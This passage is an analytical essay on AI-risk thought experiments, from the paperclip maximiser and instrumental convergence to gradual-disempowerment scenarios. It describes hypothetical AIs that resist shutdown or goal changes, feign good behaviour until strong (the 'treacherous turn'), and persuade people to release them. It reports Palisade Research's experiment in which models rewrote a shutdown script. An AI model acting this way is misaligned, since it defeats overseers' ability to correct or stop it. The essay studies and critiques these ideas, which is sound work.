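Grey goo has also reappeared in arguments about AI, as something a hostile AI might build. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, imagines an AI making diamond-like "bacteria" that multiply in the air using sunlight and four common elements. Freitas had analysed nearly the same thing in 2000 under the name "gray dust". He thought it would be very difficult to make but possible in theory, and estimated that a replicator a thousandth of a millimetre across would take almost three hours to copy itself.

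In Yudkowsky's version, an AI builds the replicators deliberately, so neither Freitas's case against accidents nor Drexler's point about incentives is very reassuring. The scenario still assumes that such machines can be built, which nobody has shown. But Yudkowsky offers it as only one example of what a very capable AI might do, and his wider argument would hold even if Smalley's "fingers" objection were correct.

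## The paperclip maximiser as argument and as game

In the summer after *Prey* came out, Nick Bostrom presented a short paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), at a conference in Baden-Baden. It is about superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. Two brief passages in the paper made the paperclip example famous. Bostrom's less well-known policy advice was to build a superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because he thought it could help protect people from the misuse of nanotechnology.

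In the first passage, Bostrom writes that a superintelligence could have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist "with all its might" any attempt to change it. In the second, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a machine's goals, and the machine turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom does not explain what the programmers were trying to achieve. The scenario resembles Wiener's bottle factory with nobody able to close it, but the paper's references include Drexler and Freitas, not Wiener.

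Unlike grey goo, the maximiser is dangerous because it can plan, invent things and anticipate what people will do to stop it.

### Who thought of paperclips

About five months earlier, on 11 March 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky had written to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, about "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He neither explained the image nor presented it as new. Bostrom must have written his paper before the conference, so the dates do not show who had the idea first. The two men knew each other's work, and Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky twice, though not for the paperclips. Yudkowsky believes he described the idea in an even earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, which nobody seems to have claimed.

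They also differ over what the example means. In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people were misreading it. *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes him calling the usual lesson "false and not valuable". In the usual version, people tell an AI to make paperclips and it obeys too well. In Yudkowsky's version, the builders want something sensible, but during training the AI acquires a different goal that looks random to them. Tiny molecular shapes that look like paperclips happen to satisfy that goal with the fewest resources.

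AI researchers call the first failure outer misalignment, because the makers specify the wrong goal, and the second inner misalignment, because the system learns a different goal from the one they specified. More careful wording might prevent the first failure but not the second. The wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, by Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, uses a new name that suits Yudkowsky's version better.

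Bostrom's text supports the usual reading of the story as one about a badly chosen goal, since his programmers make their mistake in designing the goal. Yudkowsky's message of March 2003 is too short to support either reading. He may well remember correctly what he meant, but people who tell the story the usual way have not misread Bostrom. One participant in the LessWrong discussion reasonably asked why Yudkowsky had waited so long to object.

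### Minsky's machine and a peaceful proof

In an older version of the story, an AI designed to settle the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reportedly suggested this scenario. The wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* credits him only with "possibly" originating the idea, and refers readers to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) for a fuller discussion.

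The same entry compares the scenario to *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), by James P. Hogan, who later wrote *Code of the Lifemaker*. In the novel, people ask a computer on the Moon to clear a ridge quickly. It bombards the ridge with rock from a cargo launcher and nearly kills a survey team. So people who worry about AI have drawn on at least one of Hogan's novels for comparison, but that does not show that Minsky or Yudkowsky got the idea from him.

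In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined an AI that works on the Riemann hypothesis by turning the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to do as much computing as possible. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from a known formula's estimate.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every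 step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

Yudkowsky was still worried, and called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether superintelligence had begun. Williams also considers the opposite possibility, that a model might settle the hypothesis and still struggle with practical tasks like planning a wedding, because the ability needed for such a proof may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like maths and coding.

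Neither view shows whether Minsky was right, because the conditions his story depends on were missing. The machine in the story has no goal except solving the problem, needs far more computing power than it has, and is able to take it. Claude worked with a mathematician who steered the search, and the computers they already had were enough. A system that had both the motive and the means to seize the Earth's resources but left them alone would refute the story. Confirming it would require evidence about a system's goals, and a proof is mainly evidence of its abilities.

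The proof weakens Minsky's example in one way. He presumably chose the Riemann hypothesis because it seemed hard enough to justify almost any amount of computing, but proving it took much less than a planet's worth. The paperclip example avoids this problem, because a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more steel.

The argument behind both examples combines four claims:

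- Almost any goal can go with high intelligence.
- Most goals give a system a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.
- The system's goal has no upper limit, so it never has enough.
- The system is powerful enough to act before anyone can stop it.

People who reject the conclusion usually accept some of these and deny others.

### Clever machines with silly goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the first claim the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something a system pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, not wisdom or good taste. A very intelligent machine could therefore have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

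Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. We may call him irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning around his preferences.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky imagines an alien who pays us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, so the example is a good way to show that an intelligent agent can plan to make paperclips. It is less helpful for showing that such an agent could want paperclips for their own sake, because the people in the example want the money and would presumably stop if the factories started killing their children.

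Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the thought experiment uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that outdoes people at everything should also outdo them at asking whether a goal is worth having, but the maximiser is skilled only at achieving the goal it was given. The journalist Carl Franzen makes a more hopeful version of the point in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), where he says he believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence.

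The usual reply is that a maximiser could consider whether paperclips are worth making, but it would judge the answer by how many paperclips result. Bostrom adds that his thesis could hold even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, because a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. On this view, a machine's intelligence alone would not protect us, much as the humanoids knew what Underhill wanted but kept the same directive.

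This is a strong reply to Franzen, whose argument depends on intelligence guaranteeing good values, but it shows only that a clever maximiser could exist. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy to give a real system any particular goal. He also wrote that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like paperclips than one with human-like values. That was plausible in 2012, when he could picture programmers writing the goal by hand. Today it would probably be harder to make a language model trained on human writing pursue only paperclip production than to make it broadly helpful.

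### Why it would want to stay switched on

Survival is an instrumental goal for the factories in "Autofac". Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds more generally that some things are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent systems are likely to pursue them. A paperclip maximiser can make more clips if it keeps running, so it has a reason to survive. More metal, energy and computing power would also help it make clips.

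The machine has an even stronger reason to protect its goal. Suppose its owners want to change the goal from paperclips to staples. The altered machine would be content to make staples, but the current machine decides whether to allow the change, and it can foresee that the change would lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom thinks that for software, protecting the goal may matter more than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when somebody switches off one copy, as long as another copy has the same goal.

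The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro called such tendencies "basic drives" in 2008. Bostrom disliked the term because it suggests an urge. He points out that people have excellent instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Likewise, the paperclip machine can resist being switched off without fearing death. People are in its way or, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "made of atoms it can use for something else".

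Bostrom allows exceptions. For example, a machine might change its own goals so that others can trust its promises, or drop part of a goal that takes up more memory than it is worth.

A bigger difficulty is that something can be useful without being worth the effort of getting it. A steelmaker would benefit from owning every iron mine in the world, but it buys ore instead because invading other countries would be expensive and it would lose. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Building an army or inventing new technology first would only delay the delivery.

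Defenders can answer that the steelmaker behaves well because other people can stop it, and that a superintelligence might not face the same opposition. They can add that maximising paperclips, unlike fetching milk, is a task with no end. Both answers are reasonable, but they mean that the claim about resources and survival is not enough to support the argument by itself, because how far a machine would go to get resources depends heavily on how much its goal requires and who can resist it.

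### A hundred clips, or as many as possible

In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines the machine as one that always prefers the action it expects to lead to more paperclips. In his more detailed version, the trillionth clip is worth as much as the first, and each clip's value grows with every second it exists, so the machine has a reason to guard its old clips as well as make new ones.

A small example shows how much the missing limit matters. Suppose a machine has counted 100 clips, with a one-in-a-million chance that the count is wrong. It can stop, or it can count again and replace any missing clips, which reduces the chance of a mistake to one in a billion. It can also try to seize a factory that would make a million clips. That attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, and if it fails, people will melt down every clip the machine has.

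| Choice | Clips to expect on average | Chance of having at least 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | About 100 | 99.9999% |
| Count again | About 100 | 99.9999999% |
| Seize the factory | 100,000 | 10% |

Suppose a factory has a one-in-ten chance of producing a million paperclips and otherwise produces none. A machine built to maximise the average number of clips would take that gamble, because the average is 100,000. A machine built to make at least 100 clips would choose a safer method.

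The second machine does not stop either. Counting again improves its chances by slightly less than one in a million, and since it has no other goal, even that gain is worthwhile. After the recount there is still one chance in a billion of an error, perhaps because its camera or memory is faulty. It could build a better camera, make spare clips, or design a larger computer to look for other ways it might be mistaken.

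In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an upper limit on production is not enough to make an AI stop. An AI told to make a million paperclips, if it reasons sensibly about evidence, never becomes completely certain that it has made them, so it carries on. A range, such as 800,000 to 1.5 million, has the same problem. John Danaher, a legal philosopher, goes through the argument in a 2014 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

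The second machine keeps counting because it has nothing else to do. Mathematicians, by contrast, stop checking Alpöge's proof even though it could still be wrong. According to Williams, that would require all the programs that checked it to have unnoticed bugs at the same time. Mathematicians accept that risk and turn to understanding the proof, just as most people check once or twice that the front door is locked and then go out because they have somewhere to be.

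This suggests adding a penalty as another reason for the machine to stop. Suppose having the clips is worth 1 and each recount carries a penalty of 0.001. The first recount gains about 0.000001, a thousandth of the penalty, so the machine leaves the clips alone. But somebody has to decide what to penalise. If the designers penalise the machine only for using its own electricity, it will still ignore the neighbours' electricity, and listing everything that matters to the neighbours is the kind of task Sledge failed at.

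Another repair is to let the machine stop when it is 95 per cent sure of success. Danaher reports Bostrom's answer that the machine might reach that level of confidence in a way people would not find sensible. The rule allows a modest plan but does not require one. A deadline seems better. A machine that must have 100 clips ready at midnight gains nothing by counting them after midnight, although it could do a lot of damage before then. Gallow's milk carrier has no deadline, so it could keep checking forever that it had delivered the milk.

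Danaher admits, "I don't know what to make of all this." His hesitation seems right. The residual doubt argument is valid for a machine with one goal, no costs and perfect consistency, but it becomes less convincing with each ordinary feature a designer adds. The table also suggests that a limited goal is considerably safer even without those features. At one chance in ten, only the maximiser attacks. The limited machine would attack only if it thought this was less risky than leaving its last doubts unresolved, so it would have to be almost certain of winning.

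### Strong enough to get away with it

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the last step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days instead of years, so the first system to make that step could be unrivalled. He thought that locking it in an isolated computer might not help, because it could persuade people to let it out.

Franzen replies that people would have many ways to fight back, including other AIs of comparable power. A maximiser would also need mines, power stations and factories, which take time to build however clever its plans are. The claim that it would overcome these obstacles is probably the weakest part of the argument, because it depends on how fast AI improves, how far one system gets ahead of the others and how much of the physical world it can control, none of which follows from the nature of goals.

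Still, rival AIs protect people only if they are on people's side. If several companies trained their systems by similar methods, the same flaw might appear in all of them. Multicore and colleagues also describe a slower takeover that needs no sudden leap in intelligence. As society hands more of its work to machines, a system of fairly ordinary ability might take over the rest with some narrow trick. A slower takeover would give people more time to notice, but in "With Folded Hands" the people of Two Rivers had time and still signed over their property.

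Bostrom argues that careful tests might not reveal such a system beforehand. In what he calls the "treacherous turn", an AI behaves well while it is weak because bad behaviour would get it switched off or altered. It might even learn what its programmers meant just so that it could imitate a machine that cares. Danaher objects that if good behaviour may always be a disguise, it is difficult to say what observation could ever reassure us. This is a weakness in the argument, but not a reason to trust good behaviour completely. Interviewers and auditors also work knowing that some people have a reason to pretend.

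### What a language model is trying to do

The thought experiment describes a machine with a single goal, and critics doubt that language models have such a goal. *What to think of the Paperclip Maximizer thought experiment 21 years later?*, an anonymous post, argues that the thought experiment belonged to a time when reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, looked like the best route to powerful AI. An agent told to maximise velocity might do so in a strange way that nobody had predicted. Developers now train language models first to predict the next piece of text and then to meet more specific aims, and neither stage gives the model a single quantity to increase for ever.

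This is a good objection to Bostrom's version, in which programmers choose the goal and get it wrong. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's, in which nobody chooses paperclips either and training produces a goal that the designers did not intend. Training a model to predict text might do that too. But nobody can read a goal off the program if nobody wrote it there, so Yudkowsky's followers need other evidence that real training produces goals as alien as squiggles.

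Developers have also returned to reinforcement learning to turn language models into agents that carry out long tasks. In 2025 Palisade Research gave several models a series of simple maths problems and told them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some of the models rewrote the shutdown script so that they could continue. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, one of those that had rewritten the script most often still did so, but far less often.

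The experiment supports the claim that a system with no particular wish to live may avoid being switched off because it has a task to finish. A more mundane explanation is that training had rewarded the models for getting round obstacles, and the script was one more obstacle. The difference may not matter much to the person trying to shut down the computer. The experiment does not support the claim about unlimited goals, since the models had only a few problems to solve. The effect of a plain instruction also suggests that they were balancing several things they had learned to do, which a pure maximiser would not do.

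Toby Walsh's warning about badly thought-out prompts needs a similar qualification. Walsh and Osborne describe the AI that receives such a prompt as "ruthless" and willing to do anything to achieve its goal. The prompt alone does not explain that ruthlessness, because the model has already learned many other things, such as when to ask a question and what to refuse. A request for paperclips would end in disaster only if the model treated it as more important than everything else it had learned. Training might produce such a model, but then the training would be a bigger problem than the wording of the request.

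### Universal Paperclips

Frank Lantz, a game designer who taught at New York University, released *Universal Paperclips* as a free browser game on 9 October 2017. He had started it as a weekend project to teach himself JavaScript, but it took nine months. He got the idea from Bostrom's thought experiment and from LessWrong, which he often read, so in this case the argument clearly influenced the fiction. About 450,000 people played the game in its first 11 days, and most of them finished it.

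The player is the AI. At first the screen shows little more than a counter and a button that makes one paperclip. The player sells clips, adjusts the price, buys wire and pays for machines that make the clips. Advertising increases demand. Human supervisors grant the AI "trust", which it can use to add processors and memory, and it can earn more trust by curing cancer or male baldness. Later it makes money on the stock market, buys out its competitors and placates its supervisors with enormous gifts of cash.

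Then the AI releases the HypnoDrones, which the game calls "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* notes that the game never reveals how they work, only that they put the world under the AI's complete control.

The second stage no longer has customers or money. Drones gather matter and turn it into wire, factories turn the wire into clips, and the player must build enough power plants to keep them all running. This continues until the Earth has been used up.

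In the third stage, set in space, the player launches probes that copy themselves and convert whatever they find. The player has to balance each probe's abilities, such as speed, exploration and copying. Some probes are lost to "value drift" and become Drifters, which no longer share the player's goal and are soon numerous enough to fight a war. The player is now in the position of the worried designer, facing the problem that Freitas and Merkle wanted to prevent by controlling the instructions of self-replicators.

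The maximiser seems absurd to someone reading Bostrom's two passages, who sees it from outside, but its decisions seem obvious to someone who has played the game for an evening. Releasing the HypnoDrones ends human freedom, but on the screen it is an upgrade that the player has been saving up for. Curing cancer is another upgrade. The player does not need to like or dislike people to choose either one, and probably gives them very little thought.

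The game makes the treacherous turn much easier to understand. While players collect trust, they do not feel that they are deceiving anyone, only that they are waiting until they have enough for the next upgrade. Yudkowsky told *Wired* that the game gets this part right, because its AI does not release the drones it has built until it is ready, and there is no long war with the humans.

Lantz said that playing gives people direct experience of being "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". A writer for Vice describes a friend whose screen had shown for a long time that he had explored 0.000000000000 per cent of the universe. When the figure began to move, it reached 1 per cent and then 20 over the next few hours, and the friend became unexpectedly emotional and asked the writer to hold his hand. Drexler's 36 doublings also illustrate exponential growth, but few people become emotional over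 a calculation. Watching a number stay at zero for so long also shows why a person in charge might see no reason to worry until very late.

The game is weaker support for the claim that a real AI would behave this way. Lantz designed it to be hard to put down, and it works because people enjoy watching numbers rise. Players know that paperclips are pointless and keep clicking anyway, which illustrates the orthogonality thesis well. Unlike the maximiser, though, they have other goals and can close the browser to pursue them.

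The computer scientist Venkat Arun takes a more cheerful view of the maximiser's world in *Let's make paperclips!*, where he suspects that a world committed to making paperclips would be "surprisingly rich". The game makes this easier to believe than Bostrom's paper does, since making enough clips takes finance, physics, space travel and even a piece of mournful music for the battles with the Drifters. At the end, the Drifters offer the player a new universe in which to start again. A player who refuses turns the probes, the drones, the factories and finally the computers into paperclips, reaching a final count of 30 septendecillion, or 3 × 10⁵⁵.

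## An economy with no people in it

By the end of *Universal Paperclips*, nobody is left to use a paperclip, because one machine has pursued one goal. Nick Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) describes how a rich civilisation could become just as empty without such a machine or any programming mistake. In this scenario, people compete and give up one thing after another because it gives them no advantage.

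### The mindless outsourcers

The scenario starts with uploads, which are human minds running as software. Uploads can copy themselves, so they soon face fierce competition for work. Engineers then learn to split minds into modules, which businesses rent out. An upload can rent one module to do its arithmetic, another to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to manage its affairs according to its goals. Some uploads would rather do all this themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and the others gradually displace them.

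Bostrom called this scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers", because an upload that hands over enough of its thinking may stop being conscious. Nobody knows whether consciousness needs a full set of abilities working together in one mind, as in a human brain. If it does, a network of hired modules could run an advanced economy in which nobody is conscious, which Bostrom called an "uninhabited society". In *Superintelligence* (2014) he repeated the passage and compared such a society to a Disneyland with no children, full of economic miracles "with nobody there to benefit".

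A society is uninhabited in Bostrom's sense only when it contains nobody who is conscious or whose welfare matters for some other reason. The missing children stand for any such beings, not for biological humans in particular. The uploads have already left their bodies behind, but a city of uploads who fell in love and enjoyed music would still be inhabited. Titan in *Code of the Lifemaker*, where the robots have minds and a religion, is also inhabited.

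It might be hard to tell from outside whether an automated economy had any people in it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has said in a podcast interview that developers could make AI systems extremely personable, so that they would plead movingly for their rights whatever they were really like. AI systems might therefore insist that they were people even if none of them were.

Bostrom offered the scenario as an extreme case, not a forecast. It could happen only if minds without consciousness could do the same work with fewer resources. Conscious animals evolved under fierce competition, which suggests that consciousness was useful to them, or at least not much of a burden. But evolution could only modify existing brains, and engineers who design a mind from scratch might not need to include consciousness.

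The aims of the unconscious machines also matter. If the machines shared people's aims, they might later create beings who could enjoy the results, and the empty period would be temporary. Conscious machines that cared about nobody's welfare might build a worse future than unconscious machines that shared people's aims.

An upload cannot solve the problem by refusing to outsource, because rivals that do outsource will take its work. Bostrom concluded that only a single global authority could change the rules for everyone, for example by subsidising the kinds of life that people value. This remedy is drastic, given that the danger depends on an unanswered question about consciousness, and such an authority would bring dangers of its own.

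### Steel for robots and robots for steel

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, applied a similar idea to companies in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He knew Bostrom's passage and quotes it elsewhere on his blog, but in this essay he names the philosopher Nick Land as a loose inspiration.

Alexander begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, and each replacement raises profits. Then an automated investment fund buys the company. Its batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies, and the economy keeps growing with no connection to what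 people want.

To show how such an economy could sustain itself, Alexander imagines two companies. One makes mining robots from steel, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each will sell its product for money, or for the other's product if the price is low enough.

To see how the loop works, suppose a robot takes 10 tons of steel to build and mines enough ore for 30 tons before it wears out, and that ore and energy are free. If a robot sells for 15 tons of steel, the steel company can use the 30 tons from its first robot to buy two more. The robot company uses 20 tons to build them and keeps 10 as profit. The number of robots doubles every round, so after ten rounds there are 1,024 of them, and the robot company has accumulated 10,230 tons of steel in profit.

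Both companies make a profit at any price between 10 and 30 tons per robot. If a robot could mine only 9 tons in its lifetime, no price would keep the loop going. The two companies together form a self-replicating system, though neither can replicate itself alone. Neither has any reason to consider who needs the steel.

Alexander doubts that such loops would arise. The first companies had to sell to people because there were no other customers. Later companies could sell to those companies, but every chain of sales still ends with a human customer. Ownership also traces back to people, since a person must have put money into the first company, however many funds now stand in between. A very rich person could pay to set up a closed loop, but it is hard to see why anyone would want one.

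The remaining possibility is an accident, and Alexander mentions a small one. Two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, so each round raised both prices by roughly 27 per cent. But the programs only changed prices, and the loop ended when somebody noticed.

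Long chains worry Alexander more. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and a human customer, and each serves the next slightly badly, the mine may end up doing something no customer would recognise. His example of part of a chain losing its purpose is a plan to float platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit the tiny delay as light crosses the Atlantic. As a rough illustration, if each company keeps 99 per cent of the original purpose and the losses compound, about 37 per cent is left after a hundred steps, or less than 1 per cent if each keeps 95 per cent. Real losses need not compound like this, because a customer who gets the wrong thing stops paying, and the lost sales affect companies further up the chain.

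His argument about history is good evidence of how companies start, but weaker evidence of how they end up. Bradbury's house was also built to serve people, the McClellans, but it could carry on after they died because it did not need their money. A company that sells only to people fails when they stop buying. The outcome therefore depends on whether automated companies can find enough other customers before the human ones run out.

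A reader called Graeme objected to *Ascended Economy?*, arguing that even if AI made almost everyone's work worthless within a few years, a few million extremely rich owners would remain, and the economy could change only as fast as they put machines in charge of it. Alexander had already considered what a vast economy might do for a small number of owners, such as bringing them glacier water from Pluto. This would be wasteful, but the economy would still be serving people.

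The owners' main difficulty is controlling their companies. A company told to maximise shareholder value is pursuing a proxy for what its shareholders want, and Alexander points out that it could meet this goal even if they were dead. Laws may not help much, because a clever enough company will look for loopholes. He also imagines a ride-hailing service with no staff or offices, which pays anyone who lends it computing power. The service would keep running even if a government arrested its programmer.

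Alexander did not expect this future. He thought a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. That was reasonable in 2016, but ordinary businesses have since begun using AI that is far from superintelligent, which makes a gradual path to such an economy easier to imagine.

### The factory planet

"A Disneyland Without Children" (2023), a short story by the blogger L Rudolf L, describes what this kind of economy might look like. Two astronauts, Alice and Charlie, have crossed many light-years to a planet where no one answers radio signals. An unlit grey grid of factories and roads covers nearly all its land. When they drive a rover towards one of the buildings, a convoy of trucks crushes the rover. The astronauts detect no malice, and the trucks keep to their schedule.

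A second rover gets inside and finds an assembly line making soft toys, purple creatures with black beads for eyes. Over the next few days Alice and Charlie find factories making phones, jewellery, clothes and sleek electric cars. Nobody drives the cars, and other factories recycle them. The clothes travel between warehouses until they too are recycled. The planet's computers send one another polite emails about furniture orders, offering help from customer support.

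On a strip of beach that the grid has not covered, the rover finds a skeleton in a cave, beside a cabinet of data disks. One disk holds a film of the planet's history. The film includes lines from the American Declaration of Independence and a landing on a moon, so the planet is Earth in all but name. The rest of the film is mostly headlines.

At first AI takes over routine writing and office work. A chief executive resigns because the board defers to the AI on every decision, and another company dismisses its managers to keep up with competitors. Automated companies return two and a half times as much to investors as other companies, and economic growth reaches 21 per cent a year. A government orders a raid on a company that may be breaking the rules on AI, but the largely automated police force does not carry it out. Experts recommend a ban on AI systems that maximise profit, and the companies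 defeat new regulations in court.

Then people begin to starve, because farming companies have moved into industries that make better use of the land. Companies stop serving people because AI customers are worth more to them. A revolution brings down one government without interrupting business. Crowds try to block the railway, but the trains run over them. An AI chief executive had ordered stronger trains three weeks earlier to protect its supply chains. The last person to appear in the film says he is "rich beyond all imagination" on paper but cannot find food.

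People could have stopped this in many of the early headlines, but only by giving up something they wanted. For example, a board that kept its human managers would have earned less than its rivals. The headline about the police raid is the first in which people give an order and nothing happens, and by then the companies are writing national policy.

L took the story's title from Bostrom and says the plot owes most to Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay about how AI might go wrong without a sudden takeover. The planet also closely resembles the end of Alexander's loop, but L came across *Ascended Economy?* only after writing the story. A reader with only the two texts and their dates would probably have assumed that one influenced the other.

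Christiano's essay has two parts. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure, while things that are hard to measure fall behind. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, or to raise a company's profits than to benefit its customers. For a while, improving the measure also improves the real goal. Later, the easiest way to improve the measure is to mislead people, and they lose the ability to tell when this is happening. In the second part, some AI systems have learned to seek influence because doing so helped them perform well in training. They behave well while society works, but during a crisis so many stop cooperating at once that people cannot recover.

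L's headlines closely follow the first part of Christiano's account, and include an official who reassures the public that the statistics have never looked so good. L's ending is bleaker, because Christiano's shareholders still own their companies and advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is having an effect, while L's last survivor has no such illusion.

Readers of the story asked who was buying all the toys. L answered that this exact future was unlikely but the general kind of failure was plausible. The story depends on moderately powerful AI systems, none of them in charge, whose goals have drifted enough that they kill everyone but still make cars.

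The toys are hard to defend even on those terms. Competition drives every step of the story, and it should also get rid of the toymakers, because a company that turns raw materials into toys for recycling will fall behind one that turns them into more factories. If competition continued long enough, the planet would look more like Alexander's steel and robots, with nothing as recognisable as a plush animal. The toys are there because an economy that makes only machinery would be much harder to feel sad about. L wrote the story partly because gradual failures are so hard to dramatise, and hoped that fiction like it would give people something other than *The Terminator* to compare AI with.

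### Whether people would put up with it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a similar argument without the fiction. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. When AI can fill most of those roles better, that need disappears and people lose much of their influence. The paper extends the argument to culture, where AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and to politics, where an efficient state no longer has to listen to its citizens. This is a reason to doubt Alexander's reassurance that every company ultimately exists to satisfy a person. Companies may have begun that way because people had all the money and did all the work, and both could change.

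In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out how people would respond. He argues that they describe only the feedback that makes things worse and treat society as passive, although technological upheaval has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI, and protesters have held hunger strikes against the development of more powerful systems.

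He also doubts that the same decline would happen everywhere. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and protects workers more strongly, while the Chinese state tightly controls its companies. These places would probably take different paths, so a loss of control that is both global and permanent needs more explanation than the paper gives.

This is a fair criticism of a forecast in which everything goes smoothly. It does less to weaken the claim that people could lose, since Jedlička himself notes that machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and revolutions have often succeeded because soldiers refused to shoot. An automated economy would make both strikes and revolutions less effective. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to prevent a revolution, while in L's story the trains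 keep running despite one.

Resistance is therefore much more likely to succeed early, while companies and armies still depend on people. Jedlička's recent examples all come from that stage. But early on there is also less to resist, and automation is still making many people richer.

Jedlička proposes that expectations about AI could disrupt society before the technology does. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers wrongly believe a bank is failing, withdraw their money, and so make it fail. Six months before his paper, a story about AI had given investors a chance to react the same way.

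### Ghost GDP

"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" appeared on the newsletter site Substack over the weekend of 21 and 22 February 2026. Brady (2026) credits it to James Van Geelen, founder of the investment research firm Citrini Research, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur. It is about 7,000 words long and is written as a memo to investors dated June 2028. The preface, reprinted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

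The memo opens with American unemployment at 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, 38 per cent below its peak of October 2026. The AI works as intended. Companies lay off office workers, profits rise, and the companies spend them on more AI, which lets them lay off more people. Output per hour grows faster than at any time since the 1950s. But workers who have lost good salaries buy less, and some can no longer pay mortgages that lenders had thought safe. Joe Rennison of *The New York Times* highlighted the well-paid professionals who end up driving for Uber.

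Van Geelen and Shah call the extra production "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". Fortune (2026) explains that an AI system that replaces a worker does not replace the worker's spending on things like holidays and restaurant meals.

The memo's world is full of people who are conscious and miserable, and a government could repair much of the damage by taxing the owners of the computers and giving the money to everyone else. Money would not have helped the last survivor on L's planet, who was already rich but had nobody to buy food from, and Bostrom's society would have nobody to receive it. The memo could describe an early stage on the way to either outcome, but Van Geelen and Shah do not take it that far.

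Flight (2026) replied to the memo on 24 February in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written for the trading firm Citadel Securities. He pointed out that unemployment was 4.28 per cent, job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11 per cent in a year, and surveys showed no jump in the share of people using AI at work every day. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and he argued that investors were assuming the fast phase would last for ever. The figures are good evidence that the crisis had not begun, but weak evidence about 2028. Even in the memo's scenario, output and profits look excellent in the early stages.

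Flight also predicts a natural limit on automation. Replacing office workers would take far more computing than companies now use, and as demand rises, so will the price. Once running the AI costs more than employing a person, companies will keep the person. But as AI systems become more efficient, they need less computing for each task, which lowers the cost, so the limit could keep moving.

His most interesting argument comes from accounting. A country's output always equals what somebody spends on it:

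output = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports

So if measured output is rising, at least one item on the right side of the equation must be rising too, and total demand cannot be collapsing. This argument is correct, and a problem for anyone who takes "ghost GDP" to mean output that nobody pays for.

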